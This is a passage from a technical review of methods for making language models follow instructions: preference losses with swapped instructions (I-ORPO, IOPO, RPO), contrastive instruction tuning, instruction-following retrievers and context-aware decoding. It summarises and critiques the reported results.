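L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is its frozen reference copy, σ(z) is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β sets the scale, often at 0.1.

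Although the instruction appears in every term of the loss, a model can also lower the loss by learning a general preference, such as one for longer responses. A swapped-instruction negative blocks this shortcut by pairing a response with an instruction it does not satisfy. When the same response is right under one instruction and wrong under another, no feature of the response alone can explain the difference. Some of these methods score one text response under two instructions, which Liang and colleagues' navigation losses never did with a path. The methods resemble those navigation losses but grew out of existing preference losses for language models.

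### One response, two instructions

In *Suri*, Pham, Sun and Iyyer (2024) wanted a model to write texts of several thousand words. People find it slow and difficult to judge which of two such texts is better, so the researchers kept one good text and changed the instruction.

Their dataset, also called Suri, has 20,000 human-written texts from fan fiction, books and the web, each cut to between 2,048 and 5,024 words. GPT-4 Turbo read each text and wrote an instruction that could have produced it, with a main goal and about ten constraints. It then edited every constraint slightly so that the text no longer met it. For example, a request for a first-person narrator might become one for a third-person narrator. The new instruction doesn't require a new text, whereas CAST had to generate new movements for each of its counterfactual instructions. Readers checked a sample of 30 texts and found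 that the texts fully met about 87% of the original constraints, so the labels are fairly good.

The training method, I-ORPO, adapts odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which needs no reference model. With x⁺ for the true instruction and x⁻ for the corrupted one, the loss is

L = L_SFT − λ log σ( log [odds(y | x⁺) / odds(y | x⁻)] ), where odds(y | x) = P(y | x) / (1 − P(y | x))

L_SFT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the true instruction, and λ is 0.4. Odds rise with probability, so the log odds ratio is positive exactly when the text is more probable under its true instruction than under the other one, and it has the same sign as the log ratio with another instruction in the denominator. A model that ignored the instruction would have an odds ratio of 1 on every example, and −log σ would stay at about 0.69. The gradient of this term contains the factor 1/(1 + odds ratio), which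 is a half when the ratio is 1 and a tenth when it is 9, so the term has less effect on training as the model learns to separate the two instructions.

Even when the response is kept fixed, the model may still find a shortcut in the instruction. If GPT-4 Turbo's edits have a recognisable style, such as more requests *not* to do something, the model can learn to give human-sounding prose a lower probability under any instruction in that style. Pham and colleagues do not establish how much such surface features matter, including the instruction's length and its overlap with the text.

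### Better ranking without better compliance

Pham and colleagues trained one copy of Mistral-7B-Instruct with I-ORPO and another with plain fine-tuning on the true instructions. They measured how often each model gave an unseen human text a higher probability given its true instruction than given a corrupted one.

| Constraints shown | Constraints corrupted | I-ORPO | Plain fine-tuning | Original model |
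|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 100.0% | 99.8% | 90.6% |
| All | Half | 100.0% | 99.2% | 92.1% |
| All | One | 98.3% | 91.0% | 90.4% |
| Half | All those shown | 99.9% | 97.8% | 79.7% |
| One | One | 98.4% | 81.2% | 62.5% |

I-ORPO's lead is clearest when only one constraint differs. But when people checked what the models wrote, they found that I-ORPO's texts satisfied 68% of the constraints and the plainly fine-tuned model's texts 67%. Each model failed 16% outright and met the rest partially. (People had to do this because GPT-4o agreed with the annotators' majority on only 39% of such judgements.)

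A model can do well on the ranking test without following instructions better when it writes, because the test uses a text that a person wrote. The model can pass by lowering that text's probability under the corrupted instruction, which need not change what it writes under the true one. Some constraints also go unmet for reasons that have little to do with reading the instruction. Annotators noted that the plainly fine-tuned model sometimes stopped a story before reaching the last of the constraints. Pham and colleagues blame the training texts, many of which they had truncated.

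Readers still preferred I-ORPO's texts, choosing them 72% of the time for coherence, 73% for informativeness and 67% for enjoyment. This preference is hard to attribute to the swapped instructions, because each I-ORPO training example had one constraint, while the examples for plain fine-tuning had a varying number. The test with a single constraint also matches I-ORPO's training format, which probably explains some of its 17-point lead there.

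The models' ability to tell the instructions apart was also hard to elicit by asking them directly. When Pham and colleagues showed five models a text alongside both instructions and asked which one had produced it, all five picked whichever instruction came first.

### Two instructions and two responses

*IOPO* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced input-output preference optimisation (IOPO), which uses two instructions and a matching response for each. Suppose one user asks for an explanation in under 50 words and another asks for the same explanation in over 200. Pairing each request with a short and a long reply gives four combinations. Each combination has a score, β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], which measures how far training has raised that reply's probability under that request.

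| | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|
| Short request | A | B |
| Long request | C | D |

A and D are the matched pairs. Zhang and colleagues write the loss as

L = −log σ( ½ [(2A − B − C) + (2D − B − C)] ) = −log σ(A + D − B − C)

They present this as a combination of output preferences, which compare replies to the same request, and input preferences, which compare requests for the same reply. The output preferences sum to (A − B) + (D − C), and the input preferences to (A − C) + (D − B). Both sums equal A + D − B − C, so the full objective contains one quantity described in two ways.

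Scoring all four combinations together cancels a term that is impractical to compute. In DPO's derivation, the reward for a response is its log ratio plus this term, which depends only on the instruction. The term cancels in A − B, where both responses share an instruction, but not in A − C, where the instructions differ. It also cancels in A + D − B − C, because each instruction's term is added once and subtracted once.

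Any general preference also cancels out of the sum. If training adds 5 to the score of every short reply, A and C both rise by 5 and the sum stays the same. Lowering every score under one request also has no effect. The model can increase the sum only by changing how well replies match requests, which rules out shortcuts that use only the response or only the instruction.

Ignoring a general preference also means not correcting it. Suppose A = 3, B = −1, C = 2 and D = 0. The pooled margin is 3 + 0 + 1 − 2 = +2, which looks fine. Under the short request, the short reply leads by A − B = 4, as it should. Under the long request, the long reply's margin is D − C = −2, so training has moved the model towards the short reply there too, although which reply is more probable also depends on the reference model. The scores show a general preference of 3 for the short reply, which the request raises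 or lowers by 1. The request has an effect, but it is too weak to overcome the general preference, much as in the conversations where earlier replies of "EU" outweighed an instruction to say "USA".

Ordinary DPO on the same two pairs would compute separate losses for A − B and D − C. These would be 0.02 and 2.13, compared with 0.13 for the pooled margin, and the gradient on the failing pair would be about seven times as strong as under IOPO. IOPO's objective does not require the model to get both instructions right.

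### Where IOPO's gains come from

Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2-72B to write about 119,000 training instructions with up to 15 constraints each, along with the responses and the altered constraints. For its negatives, the ordinary DPO baseline instead used deliberately worse answers that Qwen2-72B wrote for the same instructions. The table shows the share of IFEval's 541 prompts for which a response met every requirement under strict checking.

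| Training | Qwen2-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released chat model | 51.6% | 74.3% |
| Fine-tuning on good responses | 52.3% | 71.0% |
| DPO with deliberately worse answers | 52.7% | 71.5% |
| IOPO's data, comparing instructions only | 55.1% | 77.3% |
| IOPO's data, comparing responses only | 56.7% | 77.9% |
| Full IOPO | 59.9% | 78.2% |

IOPO beat DPO by about 7 points on both models. On Llama, however, DPO made the original model worse, so IOPO's gain over the original was only 3.9 points. On the other benchmarks, most of which use GPT-4o as a judge, IOPO led DPO by 0.7 to 3.0 points.

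The ablations suggest that the data matter more than the pooled objective. By the formulas given, "comparing responses only" is ordinary DPO on the two crossed pairs, with the short reply preferred under the short request and the long reply under the long one. That variant alone accounts for 4.0 of the 7.2 points on Qwen and 6.4 of the 6.7 on Llama. The remaining 0.3 points on Llama are well within sampling error for 541 prompts.

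Zhang and colleagues also tested whether IOPO does better simply because it trains on more text. They ran DPO with the same instructions and responses, and therefore the same number of tokens. This control improved on ordinary DPO on some benchmarks, fell behind it on others, and stayed below IOPO. They conclude that IOPO's gain does not come mainly from extra tokens. But the control appears to be the same training as the ablation that compares responses only, so it already includes swapped instructions and isolates the effect of pooling the four scores.

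IOPO needs about four times the memory of plain fine-tuning, compared with twice for DPO, and training took 34 hours, compared with 26 for DPO. A lower-memory version drops the matched pair D and keeps only 2A − B − C. It uses about 1.5 times DPO's memory and scored on average 0.5 points below full IOPO. The extra memory and training time don't affect the speed of the finished model.

### Mismatches that aren't mismatches

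Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen2-72B to alter each instruction by adding, deleting or revising constraints, chosen at random, so that the existing response would no longer comply. Deleting a constraint can't make a compliant response fail, since it still meets the constraints that remain. Adding one can, but a response that satisfies the new instruction will also satisfy the original. If the original instruction is to name three sports and the new one adds alphabetical order, "basketball, football, hockey" is correct for both. Qwen2-72B checked the finished sets of pairs and may have removed some of these cases, but only revising constraints reliably produces pairs in which each response fails the other's instruction.

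The pooled objective handles this case better than DPO on the separate pairs. An ideal model would be indifferent between the two answers under the looser instruction and prefer the alphabetical one under the stricter instruction. The sum of the two margins would still be positive, so the pooled label is correct. DPO on the separate pairs would train the model to hold a false preference for the unsorted list under the looser instruction. This may explain some of IOPO's lead over DPO on the same data.

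The sports example comes from *Evolutionary Contrastive Distillation for Language Model Alignment* (Katz-Samuels, Li and colleagues, 2024), which uses only the safe direction. Claude 2 makes an instruction gradually more demanding over four rounds, choosing among 22 kinds of change, and writes a new response each time. Training uses ordinary DPO, with the new response as the chosen one and the response to the previous version as the rejected one. The rejected response is a hard negative because it fails only the latest requirement.

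They compared this with two other ways of generating preference data from the same seed instructions, again with Claude 2. In one, Claude 2 judged which of two responses was better. In the other, it answered separate prompts for a good response and a bad one. The starting model was an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B.

| Preference data | IFEval, strict | FollowBench, all requirements met | InfoBench |
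|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 49.7% | 82.2% |
| Claude 2 judges two responses | 35.9% | 56.0% | 81.1% |
| Claude 2 writes a good and a bad response | 45.3% | 50.7% | 81.3% |
| Response to the previous instruction as negative | 58.4% | 57.0% | 80.8% |

The method has a large advantage only on IFEval. On FollowBench, where GPT-4 rather than a program judges the responses, plain comparisons by Claude 2 did almost as well, and nothing helped on InfoBench.

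The rejected responses seem to matter. The model fine-tuned on the chosen responses alone scored 44.5% on IFEval, slightly below the starting model. The model trained with DPO on pairs from the same data, mixed with general preference data, scored 52.9%, compared with 44.5% for DPO on the general data alone.

However, each example still has only one instruction, and the unsorted list is never the preferred response. A model that always sorted lists, whether or not the user asked, would fit this example perfectly. The variety of requirements makes such habits less useful overall, but the data do not directly penalise them.

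Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, deal with the overlap explicitly. They ask a language model for three kinds of altered instruction. If the original is "under 100 words", the altered version could be "under 200 words", whose correct answers include all of the original's, "between 50 and 150 words", whose correct answers partly overlap with the original's, or "over 100 words", whose correct answers exclude the original's. A response that satisfies both instructions can be the chosen response under either, but never the rejected one. A small program checks each constraint, and Li and colleagues keep the program only if it gets at least five of six test cases right.

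With DPO, their data raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on held-out IFEval instructions from 71.2% to 90.7%, but the training instructions also came from IFEval. Training on instructions from another benchmark gave 82.2%, the fairer figure. The best rival dataset gave 75.7%. On a set of instructions altered by their own method, the score rose from 42.5% to 54.0%, compared with 51.0% for the best rival. The main comparison omits IOPO, so these scores do not show how much the overlapping cases add to simple opposites.

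### Turning a failed response into a correct one

Fully correct responses become rarer as instructions add constraints. In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) drew five samples from Llama 3.1 8B for each instruction. When instructions had five or more constraints, they could form a pair whose chosen response met every constraint only 23% of the time. The usual solution is to choose the response that meets more constraints, but this can also train the model against the constraints that only the rejected response meets. For example, an instruction might ask for under 200 words, no emojis and a closing question. If one response meets only the first two constraints and the other meets only the third, the first is chosen, and the pair also teaches the model to avoid closing questions.

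Reverse preference optimisation (RPO) changes the instruction to fit the response. It reverses the constraint that the better response fails, so the instruction now forbids a closing question. That response then meets all three constraints and the other meets none. RPO also builds the opposite pair, in which the instruction asks for at least 200 words, emojis and a closing question, and the other response wins. The two pairs have the same crossed structure as IOPO's, and the reversals ensure that each response actually violates the instruction it is mismatched with.

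The loss is DPO's with a required margin:

L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x′) / π₀(y⁺ | x′)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x′) / π₀(y⁻ | x′)] − γg )

Here x′ is the rewritten instruction, g is the number of constraints on which the two responses differ (three in the example), and γ is 0.05.

On SysBench, which tests whether a model keeps following a system prompt over five turns, RPO raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 52.1 to 67.1, and DPO raised it to 62.5. On Multi-IF, a three-turn version of IFEval, DPO made no difference and RPO added 2.6 points. Results for Llama 3.1 70B and two Qwen2.5 models were similar, though RPO's lead on SysBench shrank to about one point for the largest Qwen model.

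The extra pairs that RPO gets from the same samples don't explain its lead over DPO. With 5,000 pairs, RPO satisfied all the constraints in 70.9% of SysBench instructions, compared with 66.8% for DPO with 20,000 pairs. The margin doesn't explain most of the lead either, since RPO's SysBench average was still 65.5 with γ set to zero.

Reversing a constraint is easier than writing a perfect response, but some reversals are faulty. In a manual check of 500 reversals, 89% were acceptable, 8% were bad, and the rest involved constraints with no clear opposite, such as "the target audience is high school girls". A typical mistake was to turn "end with an exclamation mark" into "end with a period", even though a response ending in a question mark fails both. Some reversals were valid but strange, such as a requirement to keep the topic vague so that users wouldn't understand the rating criteria.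 Few users would write such instructions, but they may still teach a model to read closely.

In *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) aim for more natural instructions. They start from a response that fails its prompt but would suit a slightly different one, and have Gemini 3.1 Pro write that other prompt. The new prompt has to describe what the response actually does without giving the text away, and Gemini may not simply delete the failed constraints. The failed response then beats its corrected version under the new prompt and loses to it under the original. Wang and colleagues connect this to hindsight experience replay, a 2017 reinforcement-learning method that treats a failed attempt as a success at reaching whatever goal it did reach. The inventors of that method tested it on a simulated robot arm, so this is a rare case of a stated link to work on embodied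 agents.

The checks are strict, so the dataset has only 282 reversed pairs alongside 1,443 ordinary ones. Even so, adding the reversed pairs had a large effect on ranking. On unseen examples, Qwen3-4B ranked the originally failed response first under its new prompt in 6.8% of cases without them and 62.3% with them, where chance is 50%. Without the reversed pairs, the model had a nearly fixed preference for the corrected response, even when the prompt called for the other. Training with them removed that preference, but left the model only somewhat better than chance at recognising when the failed response was the right one. Its rankings under the original prompts did not get worse.

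As with I-ORPO, the effect on what the model wrote was much smaller. The average IFEval score was 87.2 before training, 87.4 after DPO on the ordinary pairs, and 90.3 with the reversed pairs added. Across three random seeds, the two kinds of training differed by only one point, 87.8 against 88.8. The gap was larger on the third turn of Multi-IF, where ordinary DPO lowered the score from 69.5 to 66.1 and the version with reversed pairs raised it to 70.5. Training a model to reject a response in every context because it was wrong in one may do some harm in long conversations, where the same behaviour can be right later.

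Wang and colleagues also apply the method to tool calls. A call whose date is wrong for one request is right for another, so the same two calls can form a preference pair for each request, with the chosen and rejected calls swapped. Preference pairs can also train a model to ignore instructions planted in data, by using a response that obeys them as the negative.

### Does the same response need to appear twice?

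Reusing a response under two instructions guarantees that the response alone cannot predict its label. A large and varied dataset might do the same without exact reuse. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) tests this in a controlled setting, where a model must learn when to keep or flip a report based on the reliability of some information and the prior probability. Training worked without counterfactual pairs on the same item, as long as the data covered the combinations of reliability and prior with the correct action for each. Another preference loss worked about as well as DPO, with an average accuracy of 86%. Plain fine-tuning on the chosen reports reached only 50% and didn't learn the rule.

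This fits Katz-Samuels and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on the chosen responses did not help. It also makes the exact form of the loss look less important than whether the data include cases where the usual answer is wrong. But the task is much narrower than general instruction following, and covering every combination of two variables is far easier than covering the ways instructions can differ.

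It is also possible to use the log ratio without a second instruction. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) computes how much the prompt raises the log probability of each response, and takes the difference Δ between the chosen and the rejected one. It then sets the margin for that pair to

γ = γ_min + (γ_max − γ_min) · exp(−max(0, Δ))

The margin is largest when the prompt favours the chosen response no more than the rejected one. When Δ is 2 nats, the margin is only 14% of the way from its minimum to its maximum. Training therefore pushes hardest on pairs where the prompt does not yet separate the responses. But it still widens the gap between two responses to the same prompt, and the model can produce that gap through a general preference for the chosen kind of text.

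Preference training alone does not reliably protect against shortcuts. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared plain fine-tuning, DPO and KTO, which learns from single responses labelled good or bad. They planted misleading patterns in either 10% or 90% of the training examples and trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets.

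No method did best on every task. In arithmetic, where the correct solutions always contained certain common words, DPO averaged about 78% and plain fine-tuning 55% to 57%. Raising the share of misleading examples hardly changed either score, so the gap reflects how well each method preserved the models' arithmetic rather than resistance to the pattern. On questions about a document, plain fine-tuning usually did better, except on a dataset in which the chosen response was always "no answer". There, raising the share of misleading examples from 10% to 90% cut plain fine-tuning's score from 46.5% to 10.8% and DPO's only from 30.9% to 28.4%.

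Their instruction-following tests are less informative. Two of the three combined a constraint such as a maximum sentence length with a fixed word at the end of every sentence. These were so hard that most models scored near zero at both levels. On the third, no method changed the average by more than 6 points.

Shuieh and colleagues did not try swapped instructions, although these should help with one of their datasets. Every correct answer in that dataset contained a date, which had no bearing on whether the answer was right. If the same dated answer were correct for one question and wrong for another, the date would no longer predict which answers are correct. The "no answer" dataset would take more work, because someone would have to find questions that the documents do answer.

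## Contrastive instruction tuning

Training on swapped instructions teaches a model to tell different instructions apart, but it doesn't directly teach the model to treat two wordings of the same instruction alike. *Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) aims to do this with CoIN, which adds a contrastive loss to ordinary instruction tuning so that typos and different wording affect the answer less.

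### Paraphrases as positives

Each training example has an instruction, an input and an answer, such as "Is this review positive?", a film review and "yes". The positive example for contrast keeps the review and the answer but rewords the instruction, perhaps as "Did the reviewer like the film?" The negative example keeps the original instruction but uses a different review, whose answer is "no".

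CoIN compares hidden states, which are vectors of the model's internal activations. It takes them at the last token of the whole sequence, after the answer. The contrastive loss is

L_ctr = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ⁻/τ)) ]

where s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the example and its positive, sⱼ⁻ is its similarity to negative j, and τ is 0.05. With one negative, the loss is 0.69 if the two similarities are equal, 0.13 if the positive leads by 0.1, and only 0.002 if it leads by 0.3.

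Because the contrastive loss shrinks so quickly, CoIN scales it up to match the ordinary loss on the answer, L_ent:

L = L_ent + w · L_ctr, where w = min(λ, L_ent / L_ctr)

Training treats w as a constant, and λ is 1,000. The paper prints a maximum in the formula for w, but it describes λ as an upper bound, which requires a minimum. If L_ent is 0.5 and L_ctr is 0.002, w is 250 and the two terms are equal. If L_ctr falls to 0.0001, w is capped at 1,000 and the contrastive term contributes only 0.1. CoIN performed much like ordinary training when λ was small, and its accuracy dropped sharply when λ was very large.

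### What CoIN gains

Yan and colleagues trained Alpaca on 52,000 examples, each paired with a reworded copy. The examples came from 25 datasets in FLAN, a collection of existing language datasets rewritten as instructions. They also trained a control model on the same data with only the ordinary loss. They tested on ten tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, using six instructions per task for each type of damage. Training had included these tasks but not these wordings of the instructions.

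| Test instructions | Alpaca | Ordinary loss | CoIN | CoIN's gain over ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 52.0% | 69.2% | 71.1% | 1.9 points |
| Misspelled words | 46.3% | 65.6% | 69.4% | 3.8 points |
| Words replaced by similar ones | 45.0% | 63.1% | 67.5% | 4.4 points |
| Random characters at the end | 50.4% | 65.8% | 68.8% | 3.0 points |
| Paraphrased | 52.7% | 67.9% | 69.4% | 1.5 points |

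Yan and colleagues report an average gain of 2.5 points, though the gains in the five rows average 2.9. Most of the improvement over Alpaca came from the ordinary loss. CoIN also gained 1.9 points on undamaged instructions, so only part of its gain on damaged instructions is extra robustness. The smallest gain was on paraphrases, the only kind of variation in its training data.

Gains also varied by task. CoIN added 5.4 points on judging whether two sentences are paraphrases and 6.3 on judging grammar, but less than 2 on judging sentiment and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. On MRPC, one of the paraphrase datasets, accuracy with misspelled instructions rose from 52.1% to 72.4%, which accounts for about half the average gain for misspellings. Yan and colleagues suggest that grouping texts by meaning helps directly with such tasks. If so, some of the gain has little to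 do with instructions.

### What the contrastive term rewards

A model that ignores its instructions can do as well on the contrastive term as one that uses them. If its hidden state depended only on the review and the answer, the similarity between each example and its positive would be exactly 1, the maximum, and the model could still push different reviews apart. The term never penalises treating two different requests about the same review alike, because no negative changes only the instruction. Even a hidden state that encoded only the answer would do well, since positives share the answer and negatives have a different one.

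Liang and colleagues' navigation losses and I-ORPO, by contrast, both use mismatched instructions as negatives.

Yan and colleagues avoided negatives from other tasks because, when they tried them, the contrastive loss quickly levelled off and robustness hardly improved. Earlier research had found that language models already represent different tasks quite differently, so a model could learn little from such negatives. But a negative from another task changes the instruction, the input and the answer at once. Their reasoning doesn't rule out a much harder negative, which would keep the review but ask whether it is *negative*.

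*Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024) uses a contrastive method for language-model agents that has a similar gap. Its positive examples present the same observation and goal in a different prompt format, and its negative examples present a different observation and goal in the same format. If the observation changes along with the goal, the agent can satisfy the loss without reading the goal.

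All the test instructions specified the usual task, so a model that recognised the task from the input could score well without using them. This does not show that CoIN made Alpaca ignore its instructions. The ordinary loss still rewarded correct answers, and Alpaca already made some use of instructions.

### A retest on newer models

In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) compared CoIN with mixing several wordings of each instruction into the training data. Sadrieh tested four Llama and Qwen models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on tasks that were new to them. For each model, at least one simple way of mixing the wordings matched or beat CoIN.

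Sadrieh also measured how much more similar the hidden states were for prompts with the same meaning than for prompts with similar wording. At the end of the answer, where CoIN applies its loss, CoIN showed a larger difference than any other method. At the end of the prompt, before the answer, it had little or no advantage. We would expect this result if the loss mainly teaches the model to represent the answer, which doesn't help when the model still has to produce it.

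Moving the contrastive loss to the end of the prompt raised the difference there from 0.21 and 0.08 to 0.61 in the two smallest models. Yet the smaller Llama model's average score barely changed, the smaller Qwen model's fell by 4.4 points, and neither became more consistent across wordings. Making hidden states similar therefore seems to be a poor goal wherever the loss is applied, although Sadrieh notes that tuning the contrastive weight further might have helped CoIN.

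### Can training for invariance cause blindness?

Training a model to answer paraphrases consistently can lead it to give the same answer to every question if nothing else in the training rewards the right answer. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports training a model only to give the same prediction for two wordings of a question about a medical image. The model learned to answer "Yes" to every question, whatever the image, and its accuracy fell to chance. Adding an ordinary loss on the correct answer prevented this.

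However, correct labels do not always protect a model. In *CLINE*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2021) tested a form of adversarial training that teaches a classifier to keep its label when its input changes slightly. On film reviews, this training raised the accuracy of BERT, an early language model, from 88.7% to 91.9% when edits preserved the meaning, but lowered it from 89.8% to 87.7% when small edits reversed the correct label. The same happened on a dataset of sentence pairs.

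A robot experiment had a better outcome. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested the original OpenVLA, which had been trained on exactly one wording per task. Rewording the instructions cut its success rate on LIBERO's Spatial suite from 85.6% to 47.6%. They then trained it further on the same demonstrations with paraphrased instructions. Its success rate was then 81.6% with the original wording, 83.6% with paraphrases and 83.6% with phrasings withheld from training. A control model given the same extra training with only the original wordings still fell to 50.8% on paraphrases.

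To check whether the extra training had made the policy ignore instructions, Li and colleagues gave it another task's instruction but still counted success on the scene's own task. It succeeded in 2.8% of trials, compared with 2.4% before the extra training, so it still depended on the instruction. They also tried explicitly penalizing the policy for responding differently to two wordings, but this added no measurable benefit beyond training on correct actions paired with varied wordings.

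The wrong-instruction check matters because Li and colleagues also found that rewording the instruction had no clear effect on OpenVLA-OFT in the Object suite, where the policy mostly ignores it.

### One paraphrase and one changed instruction

*CLINE* also introduced a loss that addresses both properties. Each sentence is paired with a positive example, made by replacing words with synonyms and similar terms, and a negative example, made with antonyms and random words. CLINE started from RoBERTa and was more accurate than it by an average of 0.5 points on edits that preserved the meaning and 1.6 points on edits that changed it. RoBERTa did not get the same extra pretraining, which may explain some of the difference. The edits were made to the text being classified, not to an instruction.

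The same idea could apply to instructions. Let p be the probability of the correct answer under the original instruction, p⁺ the same answer's probability under a paraphrase, and p⁻ its probability under a minimally changed instruction that makes it wrong. A simple loss would be

L = −log p + (log p − log p⁺)² − log σ(log p − log p⁻)

The first term is the ordinary loss, the second penalises the model for reacting to changes in wording, and the third penalises it for ignoring changes in meaning. For example, the original instruction might ask whether a review is positive, with the answer "yes", and the changed one might ask whether it is negative.

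| Model | p, p⁺, p⁻ | Ordinary term | Wording term | Meaning term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the instruction | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Reacts to any change in wording | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.11 | 4.83 | 0.11 |
| Follows the meaning | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

Only the third term distinguishes the first model from the last, and CoIN has no equivalent term. But as with I-ORPO, a model can reduce this term just by making "yes" unlikely under the changed instruction. Each example should therefore also include the correct answer to that instruction, with its own ordinary loss.

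The labels that mark instructions as equivalent also have to be right. A language model had approved all 240 paraphrases used in Li and colleagues' evaluation, but one member of the team judged that 78 of them changed the task. Treating such a paraphrase as equivalent to the original instruction would train a model to ignore a real difference in meaning.

*Towards Self-Robust LLMs* (2026) uses a similar loss. It keeps the answer fixed and trains the model's predictions under a noisy prompt to resemble those under its clean version and differ from those under another task's prompt, so the prompt makes the negative wrong. But because the negative prompt comes from a different task, it may be as easy to tell apart as the negatives Yan and colleagues rejected.

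*CROP* (2026) builds closer triplets, each with an original prompt, a paraphrase and a version with one important condition changed. A language model writes the alternatives, and a separate check filters them. For mathematics problems, the paper uses these triplets to choose which tokens to train on when one model learns from another's predictions.

Tests of both properties also need a fair comparison, because an edit that changes the meaning may affect the output only because it changes more words than a paraphrase does. For medical questions, *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore pairs each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the tokens. If a model responds to meaning, its output should change more after the edit than after the paraphrase.

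### Search engines that follow instructions

Work on search has gone further in measuring sensitivity and robustness together. A dense retriever turns the query and each passage into separate vectors, then ranks the passages by how similar their vectors are to the query's. An instruction can narrow the query, for example to films that James Cameron directed alone before 2022.

In *Promptriever*, Weller, Van Durme and colleagues (2024) added instructions to about 490,000 search queries. Llama 3 70B wrote each instruction to make the query more specific while keeping a known passage relevant. Weller and colleagues argue that a retriever could ignore such instructions without penalty, because the instructions didn't change which passages were relevant. They therefore had GPT-4o write "instruction negatives", passages that fit the query but violate the instruction.

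The next table shows the effect of each step. p-MRR measures sensitivity on a scale from −100 to 100. A score of zero means the ranking doesn't respond to a changed instruction, and a negative score means it moves the wrong way. Robustness is the search score with the worst of ten prompts.

| Training | Sensitivity | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search data | −3.1 | 50.2 |
| With instructions matched to the wrong queries | −0.9 | 27.0 |
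| With the right instructions | +5.7 | 63.3 |
| With instruction negatives as well | +8.8 | 62.0 |
| With further ordinary and instruction data | +11.2 | 63.1 |

The instruction negatives raised sensitivity but not robustness, which had already improved when the model trained on varied instructions. Models with similar sensitivity can also differ in robustness. The full recipe gave Llama 3.1 a sensitivity of +11.3, similar to Llama 2's, but a robustness of only 41.6.

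The table also shows that sensitivity rose by 8.8 points before instruction negatives were added, which casts doubt on the claim that a model without them simply ignores its instructions. One likely reason for the rise is that Llama 3 was given the relevant passage when it wrote the instruction, so the instruction could contain clues that helped the retriever find that passage.

Instruction negatives may introduce their own shortcut. GPT-4o wrote them, while most relevant passages came from the original search collection, so a retriever could learn to rank passages lower when they are written in GPT-4o's style.

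*Dual-View Training for Instruction-Following Information Retrieval* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) removes this possibility by using each pair of passages twice. A language model writes a second instruction that reverses which passage is relevant. Neither the passages nor the query can then predict the label, as with the crossed pairs in preference training.

With the same number of training examples, this raised the p-MRR of a 305-million-parameter model from 5.21 to 7.57. General search quality fell from 21.33 to 19.73, perhaps because half the examples now reused passages from the other half. In a larger comparison, Zeng and colleagues added either reversed instructions or ordinary queries without instructions to the same 440,000 examples. Adding reversed instructions gave a p-MRR of 8.30, compared with 5.27 for ordinary queries, and slightly better general search quality. On a separate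 test of instructions about passage length, the model trained with reversed instructions scored +31.91, while the one trained with ordinary queries scored −23.22, which means its rankings tended to move against the instruction.

Changing the instruction can also produce the negative example directly. *Towards Better Instruction Following Retrieval Models* (Zhuang, Trinh et al., 2025) used GPT-4o mini to subtly alter either the instruction or the query in about 38,000 examples, and a stronger model to filter the results. Training on these raised p-MRR by up to 9.0 points. Neither of these two methods has a term for invariance to wording, and small models remain sensitive to wording. Before fine-tuning, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in Choi's tests scored from 0.20 to 0.48 on a ranking measure with a maximum of 1, depending on which of ten paraphrases it received.

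A retriever can respond to an instruction and still rank the wrong passage first. Let q be the query vector under the original instruction, q′ the vector under a reversed one, and d₁ and d₂ the passage vectors. The retriever's preference for the first passage under the new instruction is

q′ · (d₁ − d₂) = q · (d₁ − d₂) + (q′ − q) · (d₁ − d₂)

If the original preference is 0.2 and the change in the query vector contributes −0.1, the first passage still scores 0.1 higher. *When Direction Matters* (2026) likewise finds that reversing the passages' order requires the change in the query vector to align strongly with the difference between them. A large change in some other direction would show that the instruction affected the model but would not change their order.

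## Decoding that subtracts the prediction made without the instruction

An instruction can shift a model's output in the right direction, but not far enough. In the search example, the reversed instruction left the wrong passage slightly ahead, but a shift three times as large would have put the right one first. Contrastive decoding enlarges the shift while the model is running, without any training. It compares two predictions, such as those made with and without the instruction, and amplifies the difference between them.

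In early versions, the second prediction came from a weaker or deliberately bad model, according to *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods. In the versions below, one model makes both predictions from different prompts. Counterfactual Action Guidance applies a similar subtraction to a robot's movements.

### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, wanted language models to rely more on a document in the prompt and less on what they remembered from training. Write c for the part of the prompt to emphasise, x for the rest of the prompt and the response so far, and y for a candidate for the next token, which is a word or part of one. Bayes' rule, which LangForce also relies on, gives

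p(c | x, y) ∝ p(y | c, x) / p(y | x)

The left-hand side is high for a token that the model would hardly have produced without c. Context-aware decoding multiplies the model's ordinary prediction by this ratio, raised to a power α:

p̃(y) ∝ p(y | c, x) · [p(y | c, x) / p(y | x)]^α = p(y | c, x)^(1+α) / p(y | x)^α

In logarithms, this adds α times the log ratio to each token's log probability. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary decoding.

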